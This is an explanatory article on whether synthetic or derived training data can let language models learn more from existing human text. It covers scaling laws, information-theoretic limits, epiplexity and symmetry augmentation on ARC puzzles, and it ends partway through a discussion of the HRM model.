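# Synthetic data and the limits of existing human data: can more be learned from old text faster than new text is written?

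## Training data, the shortage of human text and the argument to be tested

Synthetic data is training material for AI models that is produced by a program rather than written or collected by people. Much of it is based on things people made. For example, a program may rotate a puzzle, produce more examples of the rule behind an exercise, or rewrite a web page as questions and answers. Developers want synthetic data because computing power has grown much faster than the supply of human writing. Researchers disagree about how much a model can learn from reworked material beyond what it learned from the original, and about whether it can gain this additional knowledge faster than people write new text.

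### How a language model learns from text

A language model predicts the next token in a text, usually a word or part of a word, from the tokens before it. The text it learns from is called its corpus. The model has millions or billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, which determine the probability it gives each possible next token. During training, software feeds the model a passage, compares its probabilities with the token that actually followed, and adjusts each parameter slightly to make that token more likely. After billions of these adjustments, the parameters hold a good deal of grammar and fact, because both help predict the next token. The long first phase of training, on general text, is called pretraining, and one complete pass over the corpus is called an epoch.

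Loss measures how poorly a model predicts text. For a single token, it is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Suppose a passage reads "water boils at 100 degrees Celsius". If the model gave "Celsius" a probability of one half, its loss on that token is 0.69. A probability of one quarter gives a loss of 1.39, and a probability of one gives a loss of zero. Researchers report the average loss over held-out text, which is text they kept out of training. An average loss of 2.5 is about what a model would get if it always split its probability equally among twelve tokens, including the correct one.

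Loss per token depends on how the tokenizer, the software that cuts text into tokens, divides the text. Longer tokens are harder to predict, but there are fewer of them. Many researchers therefore use bits per byte, which averages the loss over the bytes of the text (a byte is about one English letter). *Parameter Golf* (2026), an analysis of a contest in training small models, gives the conversion as the loss per token divided by the natural logarithm of 2, then by the average number of bytes per token. At 3.7 bytes per token, a loss of 2.53 is 0.99 bits per byte.

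Bits per byte is less neutral than its users often assume. *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them* (2026) points out that even untrained models get different scores if their tokenizers differ. Figures from *Parameter Golf* give an idea of how much. An untrained model that treats every token as equally likely needs 10 bits per token with a vocabulary of 1,024 tokens and 13 bits with a vocabulary of 8,192. At 2.4 and 3.7 bytes per token, that works out to 4.2 and 3.5 bits per byte. Comparisons in bits per byte are therefore safest between models that share a tokenizer.

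### The standard scaling law

A scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts loss from quantities such as the size of the model and the amount of data. The standard one comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, who trained over 400 models with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens. They fitted this curve to the results:

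L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The other letters are constants that researchers estimate from the training runs.

E is the loss that a perfect predictor would still have, since nobody can be certain of the next word in a novel. A/N^a is the extra loss from the model's limited size. B/D^b is the extra loss from limited training, which Hoffmann and colleagues trace to two causes: the model has taken only a finite number of learning steps, and it has trained on only a sample of the language. The last term therefore combines the loss from what the model failed to learn from its training text with the loss from what that text never contained. Derived data, meaning training examples made from existing ones, could plausibly help the model learn more of what is in the text, but it is much harder to see how it could supply information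 the text never contained.

The constants published in 2022 were off. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 data points from a chart in the original paper and refitted the curve. The paper had rounded its constants too coarsely, and the original team confirmed that its fitting software had also stopped too early. The corrected version is

L = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

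Take a model with one billion parameters. Its model-size term is 0.357 and stays there however much text it reads. Only the data term moves:

| Training tokens (D) | Data term | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|
| 20 billion | 0.356 | 2.530 |
| 200 billion | 0.153 | 2.328 |
| 2 trillion | 0.066 | 2.240 |
| No limit | 0 | 2.174 |

The first tenfold increase in text lowers the loss by 0.20 and the second by 0.09. After that, no amount of further text could lower it by more than another 0.07. Each doubling of the data removes about 22% of the remaining data term. A larger model has a lower floor, which is one reason developers increase N and D together.

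I would not lean hard on the third decimal.

The constants are specific to one corpus and one way of training. Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, fitted the same formula to smaller models on a newer corpus and got an E of 1.35 and a data exponent of 0.435. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) found that the formula describes the original runs well but predicts less accurately the further one extrapolates to larger budgets.

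The most important assumption for derived data is that D counts tokens the model is trained on once. Real training runs already repeat some data. Chinchilla, the 70-billion-parameter model that Hoffmann and colleagues built to test their law, was trained on its Wikipedia articles 3.4 times.

### From scarce compute to scarce text

Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token of text, so a developer with a fixed compute budget can train a larger model only by using less text. Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that model size and text should grow in equal proportion, and they trained their model Chinchilla on 1.4 trillion tokens, or 20 per parameter. Under that rule, a hundred times more compute needs ten times more text. Actual demand can be higher, because the rule minimises loss for a given training budget and leaves out the cost of using the model. *Agentic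 Large Language Models* (2026) explains that developers often train a small model on far more text than the rule prescribes, since a small model costs less to run. Compute was the limit while the web still held plenty of unused text. But Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, estimate that pretraining compute grows fourfold a year and web text by only 3%. At those rates, the amount of text needed under the 20-to-1 rule doubles every year, far outpacing supply. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) observes that once text is the constraint, additional compute allows only repeated passes over the same tokens.

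Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, gave the best-known statement of the problem at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in Vancouver on 13 December 2024: "We've achieved peak data and there'll be no more." *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (Yu and Xiong, 2026) opens with the line. Sutskever's reason was that "we have but one internet", as Dastin (2024) reported in *AI with reasoning power will be less predictable, Ilya Sutskever says*. Sutskever also listed AI-generated data among the possible ways forward.

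### Five kinds of training example

Arguments about synthetic data often go wrong because "more data" can mean several different things. The table sorts these meanings by what someone must supply beyond the existing corpus.

| Kind | Example | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Exact repeat | Chinchilla's second reading of a Wikipedia article | Only more compute |
| Symmetry-transformed copy | A coloured-grid puzzle after a quarter-turn, with its solution turned the same way | The assumption that the turn leaves the puzzle's rule intact |
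| New instance of a known rule | "68 + 57 = 125", from a program that can add, when the corpus has "47 + 85 = 132" | The rule itself, in a form that a program can run |
| Rewrite | A statement about where the Delphi method came from, recast as a question with its answer (a case from Yu and Xiong) | A language model to do the rewriting |
| New observation from outside the corpus | A reporter's account of last night's council meeting | Contact with the world |

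Everything here except the new observation is derived data. The council report is fresh data, meaning human-made material that the model has not yet trained on. The two categories can overlap, though. A language model that rewrites an article on the Delphi method may add a fact from elsewhere in its training, and the rewrite would then contain information from outside the corpus despite being classed as derived data.

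### The argument for derived data

The hopeful view of derived data, in its full form, needs four premises:

1. Ordinary training leaves learnable structure in a corpus unlearned.
2. Varied versions of the examples teach some of that structure, and more of it than repeats do.
3. Developers can make these versions without knowledge that the corpus lacks.
4. The gain grows fast enough, and lasts long enough, to exceed what new human data would add in the same time.

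If all four hold, developers can for a while get more out of old text than they would by waiting for new text.

Despite his remark about peak data, Sutskever has given one of the more intuitive reasons to believe the first premise. In Patel's interview *Ilya Sutskever*, from November 2025, he observed that a fifteen-year-old has seen a tiny fraction of the data in a pretraining corpus and knows much less than a model, yet knows it more deeply. An experiment by Kim and colleagues also supports the premise. They restricted their models to 200 million tokens and changed only the training method, using a far stronger penalty on large parameter values and averaging the predictions of several separately trained models. They estimate that ordinary training would need 5.17 times as much data to match the best loss this approach can reach. A sceptic can answer that the teenager also has senses and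 a brain that evolution shaped, so the depth may never have been available from text. The experiment also suggests that varied versions of the original examples may be unnecessary if better training can extract the structure from the originals.

On the second premise, Yu and Xiong call existing human text "underutilized rather than exhausted". They trained models of up to 2 billion parameters on about a tenth of the text that the 20-to-1 rule prescribes, and report that their rewrites were worth 3.4 to 5.2 times as many fresh tokens as plain repetition. The theoretical objection rests on the data processing inequality, the theorem that processing data cannot increase the information it holds about its source. Sutskever's objection is more practical. In the interview with Patel, he compared models to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours, and said that developers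 add to the effect with augmentation, which means using transformed copies of existing problems. The student becomes a superb competitor, but the skill may not carry over to other work. On this view, the variations do teach models something, but something narrower than the premise requires.

The third premise is easier to doubt. Yu and Xiong reward their rewriter, the model that produces the rewrites, for staying faithful to its source. But that rewriter starts out as OLMo2-1B-Instruct, which had already learned from other text. Some of the benefit could therefore be distillation, in which one model's knowledge passes to another through its output, and somebody had to collect the text that the first model learned from. Roberts, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) ran a stricter test in *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints*, pretraining a rewriter on the same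 5 billion tokens that it was to rewrite. Methods without a rewriter can also bring in outside knowledge. Whoever decides that a puzzle may be rotated is using knowledge about the puzzle that the corpus may not contain.

The fourth premise is probably the best one for a sceptic to attack, because it can fail even if the other three are true. It is a claim about both speed and duration, and a good result from a single training run establishes neither. Qin and colleagues found that the benefit of derived tokens levels off as a developer adds more of them, and does so sooner and at a lower level in larger models. Rewriting also uses compute that could have gone into training. Some new human text describes events that happened after the old corpus was collected, an advantage that loss on old text does not measure.

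## What counts as new information

The most serious objection to the first premise, that ordinary training leaves learnable structure in a corpus unlearned, comes from the data processing inequality. By this theorem, processing data, for example by rotating a puzzle or rewriting an article, cannot add information about the source. On this argument, a model trained on the corpus has already received all the information in any example derived from it, so if the model still fails at something, the corpus must lack what it needs. Davis Blalock, who writes the machine-learning newsletter dblalock, presented the conflict as a puzzle, since by the theorem one language model should not be able to give another any information that its own training set lacked, yet many papers report that model-generated data help.

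### The theorem and its proof

Entropy measures uncertainty in bits. For a variable W, the entropy H(W) is the average of −log2 P(w) over its possible values, so a fair coin has an entropy of one bit. H(W|X) is the average uncertainty about W that remains after someone sees X. Mutual information is the difference:

I(W;X) = H(W) − H(W|X)

Suppose a council has voted on a plan, with yes and no equally likely, and a newspaper gets the result right nine times in ten. Its report reduces a reader's uncertainty about the vote from 1 bit to 0.469 bits, so it carries 0.531 bits of information about the vote. Ten thousand copies of the report still carry 0.531 bits, and so does a French translation. A second reporter, equally reliable and with independent errors, would raise the total to 0.742 bits.

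Now let W be the source, meaning whatever in the world the text is about, X the corpus and S the synthetic data. The theorem applies when they form a chain, W → X → S. That is, whoever makes S works from X alone, perhaps with some coin flips, so S has no connection with W except through X. In symbols, I(W;S|X) = 0. The proof writes the information that X and S jointly hold about W in two ways:

I(W; X,S) = I(W;X) + I(W;S|X)

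I(W; X,S) = I(W;S) + I(W;X|S)

The last term in the first line is zero, so the corpus and the synthetic data together hold exactly as much information about the source as the corpus alone. The last term in the second line cannot be negative, because seeing more data never increases average uncertainty. Therefore, I(W;S) ≤ I(W;X).

The chain does not hold if the program that makes S has learned from other text. Blalock attributes some of the reported successes to this kind of distillation. That possibility concerns the third premise, so the rest of this section assumes that the chain holds.

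A second version of the theorem does without probabilities. The Kolmogorov complexity K(x) of a string x is the length of the shortest program that prints x and stops. For any computable transformation f,

K(f(x)) ≤ K(x) + K(f) + c

where c is a constant that depends only on the programming language. To see why, take the shortest program for x, append the shortest program for f, and add a few lines that pass the output of one to the other. A 10-kilobyte script that expands a one-gigabyte corpus into a terabyte of exercises, without random choices, therefore adds at most about 10 kilobytes.

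Random choices can add more information, but the extra bits will almost never have anything to do with the source. *Dialectics for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) defines the algorithmic counterpart of mutual information as K(x) + K(y) − K(x,y), roughly the number of bits saved by describing two strings together. According to *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity*, Leonid Levin was the first to show that processing cannot increase it beyond a small tolerance. *Algorithmic Statistics* shows that with coin flips, the chance of gaining d bits is at most of the order of 2^−d, which is about one in a million for 20 bits.

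### Primes, pseudorandom numbers, proofs and AlphaZero

The theorem is correct, but the objection also assumes that a model can use the information it has received. H(W|X) is the uncertainty of an observer who knows every relevant probability and can carry out any calculation, however long. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) attributes the conflict between the theorem and machine learning practice to this assumption of unlimited computation.

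Writing a number's prime factors beside it adds essentially no information by the standard definitions, but it can save a huge amount of computation. For example, 3,233 is 53 × 61 and has no other prime factors. Because the product determines the factors, they add no information as Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, defined it (H(factors | product) = 0). They add almost none by Kolmogorov complexity, since a few lines of code can find them by trying every divisor. For a 2,048-bit product, though, that code might need around 10^308 divisions, and RSA encryption relies on nobody having a fast enough shortcut. A codebreaker who is given the factors can compute the private key.

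A pseudorandom generator stretches a short random seed into a long string that no fast program can distinguish from coin flips. If the seed has 256 bits and the output has a million, the output's entropy is at most 256 bits, but without the seed, predicting the output is almost as hard as predicting a million coin flips. The apparent information that computation has created is all noise. A model trained on the output would learn nothing useful, so any better measure of information has to separate noise from structure.

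Mathematics raises the same difficulty. Andrew Wiles proved Fermat's Last Theorem in 1994, more than 350 years after Fermat stated it. Given the axioms and the statement, a short program could list every valid proof in order of length and stop at the first one that ends in the statement. The shortest proof therefore adds only a constant number of bits to the axioms and the statement, so by this measure mathematicians gained almost no information in 1994.

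AlphaZero, a program from the AI company DeepMind, is the case closest to machine learning practice. It became superhuman at chess by playing against itself, given the rules but no human games. The rules fit into a few hundred bytes and the learning algorithm is short, so the Kolmogorov complexity of the finished player is small. A perfect player also has a short description, since a simple program could search every line of play to the end, but the search would take time exponential in the size of the board. Finzi and colleagues conclude that AlphaZero's knowledge came from thousands of hours of computation on specialised chips.

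They also point to the tens of millions of parameters in AlphaZero's networks, but that is weaker evidence than the strength of its play. Qiu, Finzi and colleagues (2026), in *Requential Coding*, observe that a model with billions of parameters must be highly compressible if it has trained on only a few examples. AlphaZero also had an advantage that a corpus of prose does not offer, because the rules of chess determine the result of every game it generates.

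### Usable information

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, redefined information so that it depends on what the observer can compute. Let V be the set of prediction methods open to the observer. Each method f takes an observation x, or no observation (written ∅), and returns probabilities for y. The observer must also be free to ignore x. Then

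H_V(Y|X) = the lowest average of −log f[x](y) that any f in V can reach

I_V(X→Y) = H_V(Y|∅) − H_V(Y|X)

If V contains every possible function, these quantities equal Shannon's. With a smaller V, processing can increase the usable information. Suppose x consists of two fair coin flips, a and b, and y is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. An observer who can read only the first bit of x learns nothing about y, so the usable information is zero. Now suppose we replace a with y, which can be computed from a and b, and keep b. This step is reversible and adds no Shannon information, but the same observer can now read y from the first bit, so the usable information is one bit. Xu and colleagues give the example of decryption, which raises the usable information about a message's content from near zero to a substantial amount.

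Xu and colleagues describe this as a violation of the data processing inequality. *Data Checklist* (2024) argues that nothing violates the inequality, because processing only makes existing information easier to use. The second description is more accurate, since the inequality is about Shannon information, a different quantity, and still holds.

*Restoring Task-Relevant Information in Synthetic Data* tested the idea in a small experiment on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. Shuffling the pixels drastically cut the information that an image classifier could use, and a second network partly restored it by reconstructing the images. A larger classifier helped only when usable information was present. If every image is shuffled the same way, the shuffling destroys no Shannon information.

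Usable information falls short as a measure of training data in two ways. First, Finzi and colleagues point out that V limits how a predictor works but not how much computation it takes to find one, so the best predictor in V may be one that no realistic training run would reach. Second, H_V measures what remains unpredictable, whereas someone choosing training data wants to know how much a model would learn.

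### Epiplexity and time-bounded entropy

Finzi and colleagues propose epiplexity, a measure of the structure that a learner with limited computation can extract from data. They set a time limit T and consider every program P that can, within T steps, both calculate the probability of any possible dataset and draw random samples from the same distribution. From these they select the program that gives the shortest description of the data in two parts:

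P* = the program that minimises |P| + E[log2 1/P(X)]

Here |P| is the length of the program in bits, and the second term is the average number of further bits that someone with the program needs to record the actual data. At the minimum, the two parts are

epiplexity: S_T(X) = |P*|

time-bounded entropy: H_T(X) = E[log2 1/P*(X)]

A million coin flips have a time-bounded entropy of about a million bits and almost no epiplexity, because the best program gives every string the same probability. An endlessly repeated 01 has very little of either. Conditional epiplexity, S_T(Y|X), lets the program use X as input and counts only what the program must still contain to predict Y.

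The claim that computation creates structure worth learning depends mainly on experiments, because little of it has been proved. Finzi and colleagues prove that a pseudorandom generator turns k random bits into nearly n bits of time-bounded entropy for any observer limited to polynomial time, where n can be far larger than k. But they also prove that the output has almost no epiplexity, so the added information is noise. The most they prove about structure is that datasets exist whose epiplexity grows at least as fast as the logarithm of their length, assuming that some functions are easy to compute and hard to reverse. They think it likely that the epiplexity of a program's output can exceed the program's length by any amount, but they have not proved it.

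One of their simpler results does help in choosing transformations. If a short, fast program can undo a transformation, then the sum of epiplexity and time-bounded entropy can increase by little more than the length of that program, given slightly more computing time. Rotating a puzzle by 90 degrees is such a transformation, so most of any benefit must come from what the rotated copy implies about the puzzle's rule.

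### Estimating epiplexity from training runs

Nobody can search through all programs, so Finzi and colleagues restrict themselves to neural networks and estimate how many bits a training run writes into the network. Their simpler method uses the loss curve:

|P| ≈ the sum over all training examples of [log2 1/P_i(Z_i) − log2 1/P_M(Z_i)]

Z_i is an example, P_i is the model just before it trains on that example, and P_M is the final model. The sum is the area between the loss curve and its final level. This area is small for random data, because the curve stays flat, and for very simple data, because the curve drops to its final level almost at once.

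The standard scaling law estimates the area between the training loss curve and the final loss as b/(1−b) times the data term for each token. With the constants that Besiroglu and colleagues corrected, a one-billion-parameter model trained on 20 billion tokens has a data term of 0.356 nats. The area is then about 0.3 bits per token, or 5.9 billion bits in all. Encoding the text itself using the trained model would take another 73 billion bits.

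The 5.9 billion figure is probably several times too high, because Finzi and colleagues typically found that the loss-curve method gave results several times higher than a more rigorous method, requential coding. Requential coding uses two models, a teacher that trains on the real data and a student that never sees them. The student generates numbered candidate texts from its own distribution. A selection rule accepts one of them, so that the accepted texts follow the teacher's distribution, and the student trains on it. Anyone can regenerate the candidates from a known random seed, so the numbers of the accepted texts are enough to rebuild the student.

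The expected length of each entry in that list is close to the Kullback–Leibler divergence between teacher and student:

KL(teacher‖student) = the teacher's average of log2 [P_teacher(x) / P_student(x)]

Where the two models agree, an entry takes almost no bits, so the random details of the text add little to the total. Qiu and colleagues measured a rate near one bit per parameter for models trained on 20 tokens per parameter, which would put the example above at roughly one billion bits. They skip the candidates and sample directly from the teacher, which takes about 2.33 times the computation of ordinary training. The method has its own bias, because the list only grows and so still counts things the student learned early and later forgot.

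Qiu and colleagues also used the method to compare datasets of 5 billion tokens each. A model learned very little from random strings and simple repeating strings, more from images, and the most from text. In a similar comparison, Finzi and colleagues found that over 99% of the information in a large set of small images was random, such as the exact values of individual pixels. Developers can use these estimates to rank datasets, but *Compositional Objectives* (2026) notes that neither method provides a low-compute signal for each batch that could be used to train a model directly.

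### Experiments with deterministic transformations

Finzi and colleagues used elementary cellular automata to test whether a deterministic transformation can create structure. Each automaton is a row of cells with the value 0 or 1, and all the cells update at once. A cell's new value depends on its own value and those of its two neighbours, which allows 256 rules. The researchers started from random rows of 64 cells, ran a rule for 1,000 steps to get past the initial transients, and then ran it for 48 more. They trained transformers, the usual type of network for language models, to predict the row at the end of those 48 steps from the row at the beginning. The networks had one to nine layers, and the estimates are for 100 million tokens of final rows.

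In the table, OR gives 1 if at least one input is 1, and XOR gives 1 if the inputs differ.

| Rule | New value of a cell | Course of training | Time-bounded entropy | Epiplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | Opposite of the left neighbour | Loss reaches its minimum quickly | Low | Low |
| 30 | Left neighbour XOR (cell OR right neighbour) | Loss does not fall | High | Low |
| 54 | Cell XOR (left neighbour OR right neighbour) | Loss keeps falling slowly | Medium | High |

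Rule 15 is easy because, if the ends of the row are joined, 48 steps move the whole pattern 48 places to the right. The results for rules 30 and 54 are more surprising, because the two rules have the same formula with the cell and its left neighbour swapped. Their programs are practically the same length and take the same time to run, but only rule 54 gave the networks much to learn. It produces small patterns that travel along the row and collide, and a network that recognises them can predict much of the outcome without working through all 48 steps.

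A short program can produce structure that is new to a learner, but an almost identical program can produce pure noise with the same amount of computation. *Are We Ready for AI-Driven Discovery?* (2026) applies the first point to physics, where simulating particle collisions turns structure that is only implicit in the equations into a form that a model can learn from.

Even deleting information can increase what a model learns. In another experiment, Finzi and colleagues generated sequences of 512 symbols from an eight-symbol alphabet, using a table of the probabilities that each symbol follows another. A model given the full table only had to look up the probabilities, while one given none of it had to estimate them from the sequence so far. When the researchers hid only part of the table, the model learned to do both, and epiplexity was higher than when they showed all or none of it. The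 program that generated the sequences contained no method for estimating probabilities, so the model had learned something that was not in that program.

### Putting the same data in a different order

In Shannon's theory, the order in which data is observed cannot affect the total information, because H(X) + H(Y|X) always equals H(Y) + H(X|Y). But order can matter to observers with limited computing power. Finzi and colleagues ran rule 30, a cellular automaton, for eight steps and trained models on the first and last rows in both orders. The models reached the lowest possible loss when predicting the last row from the first, but never when predicting the first from the last.

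The chess experiment is closer to what a developer might do with a real corpus. The researchers trained models of 1 to 160 million parameters on about 5 billion tokens of games from the online chess site Lichess. One version of the data listed the moves and then the final position, and the other gave the final position first. A model can work out the final position by tracking the moves, but to work out the moves from the position it has to reconstruct the game. Both the time-bounded entropy and the epiplexity were higher with the position first, but the difference disappeared at small compute budgets.

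Finzi and colleagues then gave a 10-million-parameter model of each kind 50,000 examples of two new tasks. The two models did about equally well on hard chess puzzles, but the position-first model was significantly more accurate at judging, on a nine-point scale, how far ahead one side was. Some of that advantage may come from familiarity, because the judging task began with a position and only the position-first model had trained on data in that format. However, the puzzles were presented as lists of moves, which should have favoured the other model, and it did no better on them.

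### The limits of epiplexity

Since epiplexity depends on the observer, a dataset has no single epiplexity. *Financial Epiplexity* (2026) gives the example of a simulator that produces market crises to train a risk model. If the model also receives the simulator's code, the epiplexity of the simulated data can collapse. More computation can have the same effect. When Finzi and colleagues let transformers write out intermediate rows of rule 54, epiplexity dropped abruptly above a certain compute budget. The larger budget probably let the models simulate the rule step by step, so they no longer needed a catalogue of moving patterns. The researchers consider this unusual and expect more computation to normally reveal more structure in natural data.

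Finzi and colleagues also stress that a high value does not mean the structure is useful for any particular task. Learning rule 54, for example, gives a model no information about council votes. Some of what a model learns may even be harmful. When Qiu and colleagues trained a model for several epochs on 100 million tokens, its loss on the training text kept falling, but their upper bound on its loss on new text was lowest after about one epoch. After that, the information the model gained was increasingly memorised detail.

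### The case against synthetic data in statistics

Statisticians often want to estimate a quantity, such as a recovery rate, and to know how far off the estimate might be. Dale, Rodu and Baiocchi (2026), in *Synthetic Data, Information, and Prior Knowledge*, argue that synthetic data cannot enlarge a sample for this purpose. They use Fisher information (J), which measures how sharply the data distinguish nearby values of an unknown quantity θ. More Fisher information allows smaller standard errors.

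Let X be the real sample and S any synthetic data that an analyst generates from X alone. The log-likelihood of the two together is the log-likelihood of X plus a term for the step from X to S. That term does not contain θ, so it vanishes when one differentiates with respect to θ. Hence

J(X,S) = J(X) and J(S) ≤ J(X)

Suppose 30 of 100 patients recover. The estimated recovery rate is 30%, with a standard error of 4.6 percentage points. An analyst could draw another 9,900 patients at random from the original 100 and treat all 10,000 as real. The calculated standard error would fall to about 0.46 points, but the analyst would know nothing more about the treatment. Dale and colleagues add that synthetic records usually cost much less than real ones, so an analyst who gives both the same weight has an incentive to keep adding them until they outweigh the real data.

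They do not reject augmentation altogether. An analyst who adds rotated images to a training set supplies the belief that orientation does not matter, which may be hard to build into the model any other way. Their argument does not cover predictive models.

Dale and colleagues and Finzi and colleagues can both be right, because the theorems of Dale and colleagues describe the information in a sample, whether or not a particular method can extract it. A neural network usually extracts only part of it. A hospital with 1,000 labelled scans might add rotated copies and get a classifier that makes fewer mistakes. But it would need more real scans, not copies, to narrow the margin of error on its estimates of how common the disease is and how often the classifier is wrong.

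### Absent information and costly information

Let W be a fact that a model might have to state, X the corpus, and V the set of predictors that a particular learner could both find and run within its budget. The learner's uncertainty about W then divides exactly into two parts:

H_V(W|X) = H(W|X) + [H_V(W|X) − H(W|X)]

The first part, H(W|X), is information absent from the corpus. Unlimited computation would not reduce it, and by the data processing inequality, data made from the corpus alone cannot either. The part in brackets is information that is present but hard to extract. It cannot be negative, because no predictor in V can beat the ideal one, and derived data can reduce it by bringing better predictors within the learner's reach. It is clearly above zero for ordinary text, since Kim and colleagues reached a lower loss on the same 200 million tokens by changing only the training method.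 The theorem therefore does not contradict the first premise, but it does not determine how large the bracketed part is.

If the corpus contains a 2,048-bit product, the information needed to determine its factors is all present but hard to extract. Information about the council vote can be partly absent and partly hard to extract. If the newspaper report is the only source in the corpus on the vote, 0.469 bits are absent, and only another source could supply them. If the report is also in a language that the model reads badly, up to 0.531 bits more are present but hard to extract. A translation could recover those, even one based only on what can be learned about the language from the rest of the corpus.

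## Rotated, mirrored and recoloured puzzles

Symmetry transformations are the simplest kind of derived data to analyse, because a short program can produce them exactly and they are easy to count. A common test case is ARC, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, a collection of puzzles that François Chollet published in 2019 to measure how well machines learn new rules from very few examples. Each puzzle has a few pairs of coloured grids, and one hidden rule turns the first grid of every pair into the second. The solver must produce the matching output for another input grid. *Product of Experts with LLMs* (Franzen, Disselhoff and Hartmann, 2025) reports that the grids range from 1×1 to 30×30 cells, that there are ten colours, and that a solver has two attempts. In a study the paper cites, the average person solved 60.2% of one set of puzzles, but 97.8% of the puzzles were solved by at least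 one participant.

### One puzzle in four views

The first row of this table is a made-up input and output. R is red, G is green, a dot is black, and slashes separate the rows of a grid.

| View | Input | Output | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | R·· / ··· / ··· | RRR / ··· / ··· | The coloured cell fills its row |
| Quarter-turn clockwise | ··R / ··· / ··· | ··R / ··R / ··R | The coloured cell fills its column |
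| Left-right reflection | ··R / ··· / ··· | RRR / ··· / ··· | The coloured cell fills its row |
| Red and green swapped | G·· / ··· / ··· | GGG / ··· / ··· | The coloured cell fills its row |

The second and third views have the same input but different outputs. A learner that took all four rows as examples of one rule would therefore run into a contradiction. The symmetry assumption is weaker than that: if someone turns a whole puzzle, the right answer turns with it. For a puzzle p, a candidate solution s and a transformation φ, Franzen and colleagues write this as

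P(s | p) = P(φ(s) | φ(p))

A square grid has four orientations, each with or without a mirror flip, which makes eight views. If black stays fixed as the background, the other nine colours can be rearranged in 9! = 362,880 ways, which brings the total to 2,903,040 views. Many puzzles have fewer distinct views because they use fewer colours. The example above has one colour besides black, so it has only 72.

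Specifying one view out of the full set takes log2(2,903,040), or about 21.5 bits. If a program picks the view at random, those bits contain no information about the rule, by the data processing inequality.

A network can learn from the copies which differences to ignore. Many networks for these puzzles store a separate learned vector for each colour, and nothing in their design makes red and green interchangeable. A network that has only seen red cells fill their rows may therefore treat a green cell differently. *Structured Sparse Memory for Recurrent Reasoning* (2026) describes the main effect of rotations and colour swaps as learning "positional and token invariance". It finds that networks learn more about the puzzle itself from new instances of its rule, which programs can generate for some puzzles.

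### Why averaging over views reduces error

Suppose someone wants to estimate the average brightness of the left cheek in a set of portraits, and faces are perfectly symmetrical apart from random noise in each pixel. The right cheek is then a second measurement of the same quantity. Averaging the two measurements cuts the variance of the estimate in half, even though mirroring the photographs adds no information to them.

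The general argument uses the law of total variance. Let X be a training example, which for ARC means a puzzle together with its solution. Let g be a transformation chosen at random from a set G, such as the eight rotations and reflections, and let f(X) be any number computed from the example, such as a model's loss on it. Write f̄(X) for the average of f(gX) over all the transformations in G. The variance of f(gX) has two parts, one from differences between examples and one from differences between views of the same example:

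Var f(gX) = Var f̄(X) + E[Var_g f(gX)]

Now assume that transformed examples are exactly as common as the originals. Then f(gX) has the same distribution as f(X), so

Var f(X) = Var f̄(X) + E[Var_g f(gX)]

The last term cannot be negative. Averaging over views therefore leaves the mean unchanged and removes any variance that came from which view the corpus happened to contain. Mathematicians call the set of all views of one example its orbit, so *On the Benefits of Invariance in Neural Networks* (2020) calls the two parts of the variance the across-orbit and within-orbit terms.

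This decomposition is the core of Chen, Dobriban and Lee's theory of transformed training data, in *A Group-Theoretic Framework for Data Augmentation* (2019). They prove that if the symmetry is exact, averaging an estimate over the views never increases its expected error, for any convex measure of error. In practice, training software applies a random transformation to each example at each step instead of computing the full average. On average, this adjusts the parameters in the same direction as the full average would.

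Chen and colleagues also ran a simulation much like the portrait example. They estimated a list of 100 numbers that reads the same forwards and backwards, using one noisy measurement of each number. Adding the reversed data cut the mean squared error from about 1 to about 0.5. They then trained an image classifier on the small photographs of CIFAR-10, with and without random flips and crops. The transformed copies improved its accuracy, especially when it trained on only half the photographs. That fits the theory, since an estimate from a large sample has less variance to remove.

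### The limit on the gain

With two views, the error in the simulation halved. Tahmasebi and Jegelka (2023), in *The Exact Sample Complexity Gain from Invariances for Kernel Regression*, prove a general result of this kind for kernel regression, a method that predicts a value from the values at similar points. For a finite set of symmetries, the bound on the error is proportional to

(σ² / (n × |G|))^(s/(s + d/2))

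Here σ² is the variance of the noise, n the number of examples, |G| the number of transformations, d the number of dimensions of the data, and s a measure of how smooth the target function is. Since n and |G| appear only as a product, 1,000 examples with eight symmetries give the same bound as 8,000 examples without any. If s equals d, the exponent is two thirds, and eight symmetries divide the bound by four. Tahmasebi and Jegelka also prove that no method can improve on this rate by more than a constant factor.

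The theorem does not justify multiplying an ARC puzzle's three or four examples by 2.9 million, however. It applies to a method with the symmetry built in and to targets that stay the same when the input is transformed, whereas the answer to an ARC puzzle rotates with the grid. It also describes the best case. *On the Sample Complexity of Learning under Invariance and Geometric Stability* (2021) shows that the gain approaches the number of transformations only as the sample grows.

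Most developers use a random selection of views rather than all of them. If a program draws k views of each example independently, the variance becomes

Var f̄(X) + E[Var_g f(gX)] / k

So 30 copies leave 3.3% of the removable variance, 300 leave 0.3% and 1,000 leave 0.1%. Chen and colleagues add that a given number of copies helps most when the copies differ as much as possible in their effect on the estimate.

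### How many copies help in practice

The Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM) is a 27-million-parameter network from the Singapore company Sapient. It drew wide attention in June 2025 with a reported score of 41% on the public evaluation puzzles of ARC-AGI-1, the new name for the original set. ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, measured 32% on a hidden set of puzzles. HRM's developers had made 1,000 transformed copies of each puzzle. Konstantin Schürholt of the research lab Ndea tested how much each part of the system contributed and reported the results in ARC Prize's *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* (August 2025).

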